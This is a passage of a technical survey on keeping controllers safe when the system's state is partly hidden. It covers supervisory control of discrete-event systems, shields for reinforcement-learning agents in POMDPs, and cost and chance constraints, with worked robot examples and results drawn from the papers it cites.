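K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. K is observable if the supervisor never has to treat two permitted sequences differently when they look the same to it. More exactly, if permitted sequences s and s′ look the same, a controllable event e can follow either, and K permits s followed by e, then K must also permit s′ followed by e. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) states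 the theorem that a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour K if and only if K is both controllable and observable. For systems that must also complete tasks, the theorem adds a condition on which sequences count as complete. Observability in this sense dates from a 1988 paper by Lin and Wonham.

Take a kitchen with no camera, in which a cook may heat the pan and the robot may then grip it. The robot can neither prevent nor detect "heat", but the supervisor can disable "grip". Consider three specifications:

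| Specification | Controllable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| The pan never gets hot | no: the supervisor cannot stop the cook | yes |
| The robot may grip, but not after "heat" | yes | no: "heat" and no event at all look the same |
| The robot never grips | yes | yes |

If a bell always rang after "heat" and before the robot could grip, the rule against gripping after "heat" would become observable. Without a bell, no supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour that this rule permits. A designer who only wants safety can instead choose the stricter rule "the robot never grips", which permits fewer sequences, all of them safe. Safety therefore depends on whether some non-empty part of K is controllable and observable.

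There may be no single best design. Suppose the supervisor can lock the stove but cannot detect whether anyone has used it. It can lock the stove and allow gripping, or leave the stove unlocked and forbid gripping. Each design is safe, but allowing everything that either one allows would let the robot grip a hot pan. This problem arises because the supervisor can control an event that it cannot observe. But a POMDP policy has access to its own past actions, so it can safely allow every action that leads only to manageable supports. To obtain a unique best design, Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition, relative observability. It compares each permitted sequence with look-alikes from a fixed larger set, including ones the design would prevent. In the kitchen, this rules out locking the stove and allowing gripping, because "heat" still counts as looking the same as no event, even when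 the lock prevents it.

Cai and colleagues test their condition on a one-way track with four sections, where two vehicles must never be in the same section. The supervisor controls stoplights but cannot detect a vehicle moving from section 1 to section 2 or from section 3 to section 4. Suppose the first vehicle has entered section 3 and the second is in section 1. The supervisor cannot determine whether the first vehicle is still in section 3 or has moved to section 4. If the second vehicle moved to section 2, nothing could stop it from continuing into section 3, so the supervisor holds it in section 1, which is safe in both cases. Under an older, more restrictive condition called normality, the supervisor may not disable events that it cannot observe, so the second vehicle could not leave the station until the first had reached the other end of the track.

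### Forcing an event

In an emergency, a supervisor may have to force an event, such as a shutdown, as well as disable others. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) studies supervisors that cannot disable events but can force some of them. After each history of observations, the supervisor issues a list of events to force. If any event on the list is possible, one of them happens and pre-empts all other events. If none is possible, the system continues freely.

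Tong and Cai's condition, forcing consistency, requires a single list to work for all permitted sequences that look the same to the supervisor. The list must prevent every forbidden event without removing any permitted one. They prove that a supervisor of this kind can produce exactly the behaviour K if and only if K is forcing consistent. In an example with the same structure as one of theirs, a reactor is idle, overheating or finishing a batch, and the supervisor cannot tell which. The supervisor can force the reactor to cool or to drain, and the only forbidden event is a burst.

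| Forced events | Idle: can cool or drain | Overheating: can cool or burst | Finishing: can drain or complete the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | keeps both options | may burst | keeps both options |
| drain | loses cooling | may burst | loses completion |
| cool | loses draining | safe | keeps both options |
| cool or drain | keeps both options | safe | loses completion |

No row prevents the burst and preserves every permitted event, so the specification is not forcing consistent. As with the three relief lines, checking pairs would miss the conflict, because for any two of the reactor's conditions there is a list that works. If the designer only needs to prevent the burst, forcing "cool" is enough, but an idle reactor can then no longer drain.

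Tong and Cai also show that the union of two forcing-consistent specifications may not be forcing-consistent, so there is generally no single most permissive supervisor. Their intersection may also fail the condition, even when the supervisor can observe every event. For example, if a machine must next do either f₁ or f₂, a supervisor can enforce a ban on f₁ by forcing f₂, or a ban on f₂ by forcing f₁, but it cannot enforce both bans.

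### The computational cost

When the policy can see the state, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a safe policy exists. For hidden states, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) list the problem as EXPTIME-complete. It can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The number of possible supports, which are non-empty subsets of the states, grows exponentially, from about a million with 20 states to about 10³⁰ with 100.

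Any non-empty subset of a manageable set is also manageable, since an action that is safe in every state of the larger set is safe in every state of the smaller one. The algorithm in the 2007 paper therefore stores only the largest manageable sets. This often saves work, but the worst case is still exponential. Discrete-event systems have a similar problem. Zhang and Cai note in *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017) that finding a single supervisor for a whole system is NP-hard, and that the supervisor's size grows exponentially with the number of components and specifications. They instead build smaller supervisors for parts of the system, then add coordinators to resolve conflicts between them.

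*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which the environment may choose the transition probabilities at each step from a known range. Deciding whether a policy can guarantee safety in these models is still EXPTIME-complete, so not knowing the exact probabilities adds little to the difficulty.

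Allowing a little risk makes the problem harder. The subset construction always gives an answer when the bound on risk is zero. If the bound is 5% and the system runs forever, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy keeps the probability of ever entering the unsafe set within the bound. This is because checking a zero bound requires only the set of possible states, and there are finitely many such sets, while checking a 5% bound requires exact beliefs, and a system that runs forever can pass through infinitely many of those.

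| Question, over unlimited time | Visible state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy stay safe with certainty? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a policy stay safe with some positive probability? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a policy keep the risk within a given bound, such as 5%? | polynomial time | undecidable |

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every POMDP, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular policy keeps a particular system's risk below 5%. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited, because a program can then, in principle, check every deterministic policy. For the related problem of reaching a target, even approximation can be impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always distinguish systems in which some plan almost always succeeds from those in which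 every plan almost always fails.

This changes if the policy sometimes learns the state with certainty. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which each state the system visits has a positive probability of being revealed to the policy. For these models, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of success to any chosen accuracy in exponential time, for a broad class of objectives that includes safety. The kitchen robot's camera does not meet the condition, because the policy cannot be certain from either of its reports whether the pan is hot. A perfectly reliable thermometer would meet it, even if it gave a reading after only one action in ten, chosen at random.

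## How does a shield keep a learning agent out of hidden unsafe states?

The subset construction can establish whether a safe policy exists, but a robot that learns by trial and error has no fixed policy to check, because its policy keeps changing during training. Early on, it chooses actions almost at random. A shield restricts which actions it can take. Before training, a program computes the belief supports from which the robot can still satisfy the constraint. During training, the shield blocks every action that could lead to any other support. The robot can try the remaining actions in any order without breaking the constraint.

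*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of connecting a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if necessary, for example with braking. Carr and colleagues, who ran the main experiments on shields for agents in environments with hidden states, use a pre-shield.

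### The method step by step

For example, suppose a delivery robot moves along a corridor of six cells. Cell 6 is a stairwell, the only unsafe state. Cell 5 is a slope, and a robot on it rolls into the stairwell whatever action it takes. The action "forward" moves the robot one cell, or two if its wheels slip, and "wait" keeps it in place in cells 1 to 4. The robot's only sensor detects a strip of tape on the floor of cell 3.

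The program first uses the subset construction to find the supports from which the robot can stay safe. These are all the sets drawn from cells 1 to 4, where the robot can always wait. Junges and colleagues call such a collection of supports a winning region.

While the robot runs, the shield repeats three steps:

1. Update the belief support with the latest action and observation.
2. For each available action, work out every support that could come next, one for each possible observation.
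3. Allow the action only if all of those supports are in the winning region.

| What has happened | Belief support | Possible cells after "forward" | "Forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is at the start | {1} | 2, 3 | allowed |
| One move, no tape detected | {2} | 3, 4 | allowed |
| One move, tape detected | {3} | 4, 5 | blocked |

A shield that only checked whether the next cell was unsafe would let the robot move from cell 3 onto the slope, where it would be too late to avoid an unsafe cell. Without the sensor, the support after one move would be {2, 3}, and the shield would have to block "forward" even when the robot was in cell 2.

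### Finding the region with a satisfiability solver

Listing every support is impossible for most models. In one benchmark used by Junges and colleagues, a robot must tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones on a 6 × 6 grid. The model has 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports. Junges and colleagues therefore search for simple safe policies and build the region from the supports where those policies work.

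The search uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a list of logical conditions true. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation, which states it can reach, and a rank for each state that must fall along some path to the goal. The conditions are:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
- If the policy can reach a state and may take some action there, it can reach every possible successor.
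- It cannot reach an unsafe state.
- From every state it can reach, some allowed action may lead to a state with a lower rank, unless the robot is already at the goal.

Any solution is a safe policy, but it responds only to the latest observation, and many problems need memory. In the paper's small example maze, three corridor cells look the same. Cheese lies south of the middle one, and traps lie south of the outer two. A mouse that starts in an outer cell must first go north and later go south from the middle cell, which no policy without memory can do because the observation is the same in both cells.

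The solver overcomes this by reusing its own results. It first finds a policy that works from the two top corners of the maze, then adds that policy to the model as a single action, called a shortcut. Taking the shortcut counts as reaching the goal from any state where the policy works and as a failure from any other. In the next round, "go north, then take the shortcut" solves the problem for the outer cells. The solver continues until it finds no new supports. The more efficient version of the algorithm builds the shortcuts into the logical conditions.

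The resulting region may be smaller than the largest possible one, so the shield may block some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one. On twelve benchmark models, the method took between 2 seconds and about 12.5 minutes on one core of a laptop. A standard model checker that handled the full collection of supports finished only three of the twelve within the limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

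### Dead ends

A shield that only avoids unsafe states can keep a robot safe and still let it fail at its task. Suppose the corridor has a side room whose door locks behind the robot. Nothing in the room is dangerous, so the shield would let the robot in. The robot would then never deliver anything, and a learning agent would gain no reward from the rest of the episode.

Carr and colleagues therefore use "reach and avoid" specifications, which require the agent to enter an unsafe state with probability zero and eventually reach a goal with probability one. They also warn that shields for avoidance alone may block every action. That cannot happen if, as Junges and colleagues require, every support in the region has an action that stays in the region. But the side room meets this condition too, because waiting is always allowed there. The reach requirement removes the side room from the region,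 because every remaining support must have a path to the goal that stays in the region.

The shield keeps that path open but cannot make the agent follow it. If the agent keeps trying every allowed action, as most learning algorithms do when they explore, it will reach the goal with probability one, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

### Experiments with learning agents

Carr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, tested shields in six simulated grid environments:

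| Environment | Task | What is hidden | States | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | leave a maze of traps | own position | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | cross a grid without collisions or an empty battery | exact position and battery level | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock, collect no dangerous one | which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | the robot, unless near or scanned | 4,232 | 142 s |
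| Intercept | catch a robot before it escapes | the robot, outside a limited view | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | cross a grid without meeting patrols | the patrols' exact positions | 5,976 | 167 s |

They used five deep reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. The violation counts they report are for REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes in each environment, with at most one violation possible per episode. On average across the six environments, the agent without a shield broke the constraint in 3,153 training episodes (63%) and another 1,023 times after training, while the shielded agent never broke it.

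The theory predicts these zeros because the shield used the correct transition graph of each simulated environment. They show that the software works, but give little evidence of how often an engineer could write down a correct graph for a real robot. The learning results are more informative, because a shield could plausibly have harmed learning by preventing exploration.

Shielding mostly helped. In the Obstacle environment, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, which leaves little chance of finding the exit. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. In the Avoid environment, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, out of the patrols' reach, and earned an average reward of −100, compared with a best possible reward of 991.

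The shield made little difference in Evade, where it rarely blocked anything and the collisions it prevented were improbable. A random policy reached the door in only 8% of episodes with a shield, against about 1% without one. In Refuel, the unshielded agent earned more when episodes were very short. It could often reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shield made the agent turn back to recharge and run out of time. The reward lost to this hard constraint shrank as the episodes got longer.

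### Why knowing the possible states is not enough

The shield contains a state estimator, which tracks the belief support. Carr and colleagues tested whether this information was enough by giving it to agents without a shield. It helped them learn faster in some environments, though less than the shield did, and they still made unsafe choices.

In one collision in Obstacle, a DQN agent that received the belief support as input could have been in either of two columns of the grid. Moving south was a good choice in the first column but risked hitting a trap in the second. The agent estimated the long-run reward of going south at 784, the highest of its four options, with west next at 733. It went south twice and hit a trap, for a penalty of 1,000. When the support contained only cells in the second column, the same agent valued south at −456. It had therefore learned that south was dangerous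 there, but it still preferred south while the first column remained possible.

An estimator describes where the system may be now, but it does not describe where each action may lead or forbid any action. An agent that maximises average reward will accept a small chance of disaster if the expected gain is large enough. More information doesn't necessarily change this. In another test on Obstacle, an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed, yet it performed far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

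### Removing the shield

A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it is too cautious or because the finished policy is easier to analyse without it. After 1,000 shielded episodes, Carr and colleagues tried both switching the shield off at once and applying it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
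|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

An agent trained behind a shield never experiences the consequences of blocked actions, so it has no reason to avoid them once the shield is removed. Fading the shield out lets the agent try a few of these actions and learn from the penalties while the shield still blocks most of them. This greatly reduces violations, but a hard constraint allows none, and each of the five that remained after training would have been a crash or a similar failure. Fading is suitable in a simulator, or where the unsafe states are merely undesirable.

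### What the engineer must know in advance

A shield needs no transition probabilities and no rewards. It does need the unsafe set, the possible starting states, the observations that each state can produce, and a graph of which transitions are possible. Carr and colleagues prove that the requirement on the graph depends on the specification:

| Specification | Transitions that the model must include | Effect of an extra transition | Effect of a missing transition |
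|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe states | all that can happen, and possibly more | the shield may be too strict | the system may become unsafe |
| Reach a goal and avoid unsafe states | exactly those that can happen | the goal may be out of reach | the system may become unsafe |

The theorem on avoidance requires the model to include every real transition. The sentence introducing the theorem wrongly gives the converse, that every transition in the model must exist in reality.

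When the robot only has to avoid unsafe states, an extra transition in the model only adds possibilities that the shield must guard against, but when the robot must also reach a goal, an extra transition can add an exit that doesn't exist. For example, if the model includes a chance that the side room's door will open again but the lock has actually jammed, the shield will let the robot into the room, where it will stay safe but never get out.

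A missing transition is worse. Suppose the engineer's model of the corridor is correct except that it omits the slip from cell 3 to cell 5. The robot moves forward from cell 1, slips, and detects the tape, so its support is {3}. In the model, "forward" now leads only to cell 4, which is in the winning region, so the shield allows it. If the wheels slip one time in five, the robot has a 20% chance of landing on the slope and falling down the stairs. The shield has made no calculation error, and it will track the support as {4} while the robot is in cell 5, because neither cell has tape and no observation contradicts the model.

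The software can sometimes detect an unmodelled transition. If the transition produces an observation that the model rules out, the updated support is empty, and the software can stop the robot or alert someone. But the accident may come first, so for pure avoidance it is safer to add every transition that might be possible and accept a stricter shield. In the extreme case, where any action might lead to any state, the shield would allow no actions.

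### Shields for larger models

The models in these experiments have at most a few thousand states. Researchers handle larger models by dividing them into parts and computing a region for each part.

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, apply shielding to robots that plan as they go. Their planner, POMCP, simulates thousands of possible futures before each action, starting from a sample of the states the robot may be in. On a grid with four rooms, the program first computes the winning region for the room that contains the goal. In the neighbouring rooms, exits that lead into that region count as goals, and the program works outwards until every room has a winning region.

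With a one-hour limit, computing a single region for the whole model failed on three of nine benchmarks, while dividing the model succeeded on all nine. The largest had 1.2 million states, but one of the three failures had only 1,081, because the number of supports matters more than the number of states. Over ten runs of each model, no shielded planner visited an unsafe state, but the unshielded planner did on every model, up to 192 times per run on average. Each step took at most about 2.5 times as long with a shield as without one, and always less than 1.5 seconds.

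Sheng and colleagues also compared blocking unsafe actions only at the robot's next step with blocking them throughout the simulated futures. On the 1,081-state model, the average return was −248 when the shield checked only the next step and 934 when it checked every simulated step. With the next-step check alone, the planner estimates the value of actions from simulated futures that include moves the shield will later block.

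These shields have two weaknesses. The planner represents the belief by a sample, initially of 10,000 states, so it can miss a possible but very unlikely state, and the shield then does not guard against it. Ten runs are too few to reveal such rare failures. The divided region can also be smaller than the region for the whole model. Sheng and colleagues give an example of a cell from which the only safe route goes back through the previous room, a route that the whole-model method finds but the divided one misses.

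Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, apply the idea to learning agents. Each part of the model has its own shield, which tracks the possible states in that part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow. Some of their computation times were:

| Environment | States in whole model | Single shield | Shields for parts |
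|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Among the models whose full sizes the paper gives, a single shield was feasible up to about 10,000 states and divided shields up to about 49,000. This is about a fivefold gain, whereas the paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environments. Agents with divided shields had no violations. During training, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

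The safety theorem in the 2025 paper covers only actions that every shield allows, and it does not show that such an action always exists. If the robot may be in either of two parts, and one shield allows only "left" while the other allows only "right", no action is allowed by both. The boiler with two relief lines had the same problem. A grid robot can perhaps stand still until an engineer resolves the conflict, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight to wait for one.

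### Sampling a policy and then checking it

Another approach drops the shield and verifies a finished controller. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, combine a planner that works by sampling, which scales well but proves nothing, with a model checker that can prove a controller safe but does not have to find it. Their method, CPLUS, works as follows:

1. Ask the planner which action it would take after various histories.
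2. Generalise from the answers to a controller with finitely many memory states.
3. Compute the exact probability that this controller stays safe.
4. If the probability exceeds the required threshold, stop. Otherwise, take a set of unsafe runs, find a point where the controller departs from the planner's advice, and return to step 1 with that history added.

Step 3 is fast because a fixed controller leaves no choices open. The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, a process with only random transitions, which a program can check in polynomial time. The planner's suggestions may be bad, but a bad controller will not pass the check. The method may still fail to find a good controller, or run forever.

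CPLUS did best where the controller needed a long memory. In one test, a robot that cannot tell the cells of a hallway apart must go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in 600 seconds. Storm, an established model checker, solved the same problem in about a second. On random 20 × 20 grids with holes, CPLUS never found a controller with more than a 50% chance of staying safe. PAYNT found one for four of five grids in a hundredth of a second, and Storm found nothing useful. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several such tools side by side.

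CPLUS does not replace a shield, because it produces one finished controller and does not protect an agent that is still learning. It also needs exact transition probabilities, and it defines failure by observations, which suits a visible crash better than hidden damage. Its threshold must be below 100%, so it can prove that a controller is safe with probability above 0.99, but not with certainty. On the 270-state Refuel model, it took 5 seconds to find a controller with more than a 50% chance of success. Junges and colleagues had needed 2 seconds, on a different computer, to find a policy that succeeds with probability one. The graph-based method is the better choice where certainty is possible, while CPLUS is useful for problems like the two relief lines, where a hard-constraint shield has no action it can allow.

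## What does it mean to satisfy a hidden-state constraint on average or with high probability?

If a boiler has a cracked relief line, its controller may have no action that is certain to be safe. The designer then has to accept some risk and limit either the average harm or the probability of any harm. Both limits average over the hidden states that fit the same history, which is unavoidable because the policy cannot tell those states apart. But the usual constraints also average over different histories, so a policy can take a large risk after one observation if it takes a small one after another.

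### From costs on states to costs on beliefs

A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with an expected-cost constraint. The best policy earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost, counted from the starting belief, within the limit ĉ. Since the true state s is hidden, the planner replaces the cost C(s, a) with its average over the belief:

C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a)

If gripping a hot pan costs 1 and the pan is hot with probability 2.7%, gripping costs 0.027.

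This replacement is exact if the belief is correct. An observation-based policy chooses its action from the history alone, so the choice adds no information about the state beyond what the history gives. The average cost of the action across all runs with the same history is therefore C(b, a), and averaging over histories gives the expected cost in the true states. A planner can therefore limit average damage even if no sensor ever detects it.

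### The rover and the rocky tunnel

Ho and colleagues show what such a limit permits with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers the most reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. The limit on the expected total cost is 5.

In the hand-solved version, the rover can take tunnel B from the start, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. If it heads for tunnel A instead, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether the tunnel is rocky. The rover can then drive through A for a reward of 12 or turn away for a smaller reward. The sensor reports "rocky" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

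| Report | Probability of report | Probability that A is rocky | Expected cost of driving through A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rocky" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| "clear" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The optimal policy is to drive through A after either report. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, exactly the limit, and it earns 12. After a "rocky" report, the rover could still turn away and keep its expected cost below 5, but it drives on at an expected cost of 8. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". When they simulated the example with a sensor that was right 85% of the time, a standard planner for constrained POMDPs went over the limit in 51% of runs.

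The optimal policy ignores the sensor. A rover without a sensor would also have an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5 in tunnel A, so it could enter too. The limit applies only to the starting belief, and nothing the rover learns later changes what it may do.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the cost represents. A company that runs a thousand rovers from a shared stock of spare wheels is concerned with the average cost, which the policy keeps at 5. A limit on the average is much harder to defend if each run puts a different person at risk. The fact that a drug is harmless to patients with normal blood tests does not protect a patient whose test suggests kidney damage.

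The policy also works poorly for the many robots that replan after each observation. A rover that replans after a "rocky" report solves a new problem with a limit of 5, so it turns away. In 100 simulated runs, this rover earned 6.12 on average, while one that took tunnel B from the start would have earned 10. The replanning rover headed for A only because its original plan was to drive through whatever the sensor reported. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, criticise several planners for this mismatch. These planners enforce the average limit only from the current belief and don't account for the robot enforcing it again later.

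### A limit at every belief

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every history the policy can reach. The expected cost of the actions so far, plus the expected cost of the rest of the run, must never exceed ĉ. The planner can track this as a budget d, which starts at ĉ and changes with each action:

d′ = (d − C(b, a)) ÷ γ

From each belief, the expected cost of the rest of the run must not exceed the current budget. Dividing the budget by the discount factor γ puts it on the same scale as future costs, which the planner discounts from the new step onwards.

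In the cave, approaching tunnel A costs nothing, so the budget is still 5 when the sensor reports. If it reports "rocky", driving through A would cost 8, which exceeds the budget, so the rover may not do it. The best remaining policy is to take tunnel B from the start, which lowers the reward from 12 to 10.

With the original limit, the best policy may have to randomise, for example by tossing a coin between a plan that exceeds the limit and one that stays below it. With a limit at every belief, each plan the coin might select must satisfy the limit on its own, so the rover can use the better one. Ho and colleagues prove that an optimal policy without randomisation exists whenever at least one policy satisfies these limits.

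They compared the two kinds of limit on several simulated problems. "Tunnels", a larger version of the cave, has three tunnels, and the more rewarding ones are more likely to be rocky. In rock sampling, a rover collects rocks of unknown quality.

| Problem | Reward, limit at start only | Runs over budget | Reward, limit at every belief | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
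| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 grid | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0% |

The stricter limit reduced the reward by between 2% and 39%. Each planner had five minutes, so some of the loss may come from incomplete search rather than the limit.

A run goes "over budget" here when the expected costs, calculated from the rover's beliefs, exceed the limit. Even at a rate of 0%, the actual wheel damage can exceed the limit. For example, a rover may still enter tunnel A after a "clear" report, at an expected cost of 2, but one time in five it will hit rocks and suffer damage of 10, twice the limit. The stricter rule forbids only actions whose expected cost is too high given what the rover has observed so far.

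### Chance constraints over a whole run

A chance constraint that applies from the starting belief has the same loophole. Under a 5% limit, a kitchen robot that grips only after a "cool" report uses up 2% and picks up the pan in 74% of runs. It can use the other 3% by also gripping after 37.5% of "hot" reports:

0.02 + 0.26 × 0.375 × 0.31 ≈ 0.05

The robot now picks up the pan in 84% of runs and still satisfies the constraint. But in about one run in ten, it grips a pan that it believes has a 31% chance of being hot.

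*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out that RAO*, an algorithm by Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues for finding policies under chance constraints, is limited to policies that do not randomise. This restriction prevents the coin toss, but the constraint still averages over observations. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example without randomisation in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023). After some action, a robot receives one of three equally likely observations, which leave it with a 10%, 100% or 100% probability of being safe. The average is 70%, so the action passes a test that requires 70%, even though one observation leaves the robot with a 90% probability of being unsafe.

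According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, RAO* partly corrects this by reapplying the chance constraint at every belief from which the robot still has to act. In the kitchen, the robot could then not grip after a "hot" report, because its risk from that belief onwards would be 31%.

To calculate the risk of a whole run, a planner must avoid counting the same failure twice. After each step, it removes the unsafe states from the belief and rescales the rest, so only runs that are still safe continue. If 10% of runs fail at one step and 20% of the survivors fail at the next, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Rewards depend on the full belief, including the unsafe states, so the planner needs two sets of probabilities for future observations, one for reward and one for risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman sample observations from one set and reweight them to get the other.

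A limit on each step is simpler but weaker than a limit on the whole run. Suppose the probability of being in an unsafe state is 1% at each of 50 steps. If all 50 figures refer to the same possible accident, such as a hot pan that the robot keeps holding, the total risk is 1%. If each step brings an independent danger, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider it a drawback of whole-run constraints that a fixed threshold becomes harder to meet as the planner looks further ahead. But a pedestrian's risk does accumulate over a longer run, and a limit that applies to each step separately does not account for this. A designer who prefers step limits can still control the total risk by making them strict enough. With 50 steps, a limit of 0.1% on each keeps the total at or below 5%, because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities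 at each step.

The 2018 paper also studies limits on the probability that a run's total payoff falls below some level. A gambler might want to maximise expected profit while keeping the loss below a certain amount with probability 0.9. For the rover, a similar rule would require total damage to stay at or below 5 in 90% of runs. Always driving through tunnel A gives an average damage of 5 but breaks this rule, because the damage is 10 in half of all runs.

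### Rules about the belief itself

Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, define safety directly over the belief. A system is safe if the belief never assigns the unsafe set a probability greater than λ. Whether a system meets this definition is undecidable in general, but it can sometimes be proved. One method is to find a function V over beliefs that is at most 1 at the starting belief and, wherever it is at most 1, decreases with every belief update, whatever the action and observation. The belief then never leaves the region where V is at most 1. If every belief in that region gives the unsafe set a probability of at most λ, the system is always safe. If no one finds such a function, whether the system is safe remains unknown.

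In *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021) allow constraints on how the belief changes over time. For example, the probability of being in the unsafe set might have to eventually fall below 0.1 and stay there. They call these constraints "subjective" because the robot should avoid an action if it believes the action will violate them.

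Whether a robot satisfies a limit on its beliefs depends on how much it finds out as well as on what it does. Suppose the kitchen robot's belief that it is holding a hot pan must never exceed 5%, and the robot grips only after a "cool" report. Its belief after gripping is 2.7%, so it complies. If the robot also has the damage alarm, which goes off a second after it grips a hot pan, then in 2% of runs the alarm sounds, the belief jumps to 100%, and the robot breaks the rule. The alarm doesn't change how often the robot's hand burns, but the robot could comply again by switching the alarm off.

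Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2023 paper avoids this problem with a rule that has two settings, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − ε, every belief in the sequence the robot goes through must be safe with probability at least δ. An ε of 2% would allow for the alarm. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.7, the rule rejects the action with three possible observations, because one of the resulting beliefs is only 10% safe. The rule also speeds up planning, because the planner can use the same observation probabilities for reward and safety. In the paper's simulations, planning was much faster than with the chance-constrained baseline but the robots did equally well at avoiding collisions, so the evidence for this rule so far is mainly about computing time.

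Ho and colleagues' method instead subtracts from the budget the cost each action was expected to have when the robot took it. A later alarm does not change that amount, but it does raise the expected cost of continuing to hold the pan.

### What happens if the belief is wrong?

All these calculations depend on the belief being correct. The kitchen robot's belief would be wrong if its camera were right only 60% of the time, instead of the 80% in its model. The robot grips after every "cool" report, and each of the four seconds it holds a hot pan adds a cost of 1.

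| Requirement | Robot's figure | Actual figure | Is it satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | no |
| Risk of ever holding a hot pan at most 3% | 2% | 4% | no |
| Belief that the pan in its hand is hot at most 5% | 2.7% | 6.9% of gripped pans | yes |

The robot breaks the limits on average cost and risk without noticing, because they concern the true state. It still satisfies the belief rule, which concerns only its own estimate, while damaging its hand more than twice as often as it expects. A belief rule is in effect an observation constraint, because the robot can always check whether it is complying, but whether compliance protects anyone depends on the model. Applying a cost limit or a chance constraint at every belief does not help here, because the robot would still compare an incorrect estimate with the limit. To leave a margin for error, a designer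 needs some idea of how wrong the belief may be.

Approximate planning adds another source of error even when the model is right. In ConstrainedZero, Moss and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from a belief, and adjust the target level of safety during planning. They acknowledge that this adjustment may miss the desired level when the planner relies on approximations, and that planning without it would not guarantee that level either. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) object that the network is trained before the robot is in use, so the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown.

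### Policies with a short memory

A learning agent that doesn't know the transition and observation probabilities cannot calculate its belief. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act only on a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. The method treats each window as if it were a fully visible state, which turns the task into an ordinary constrained decision problem with finitely many states.

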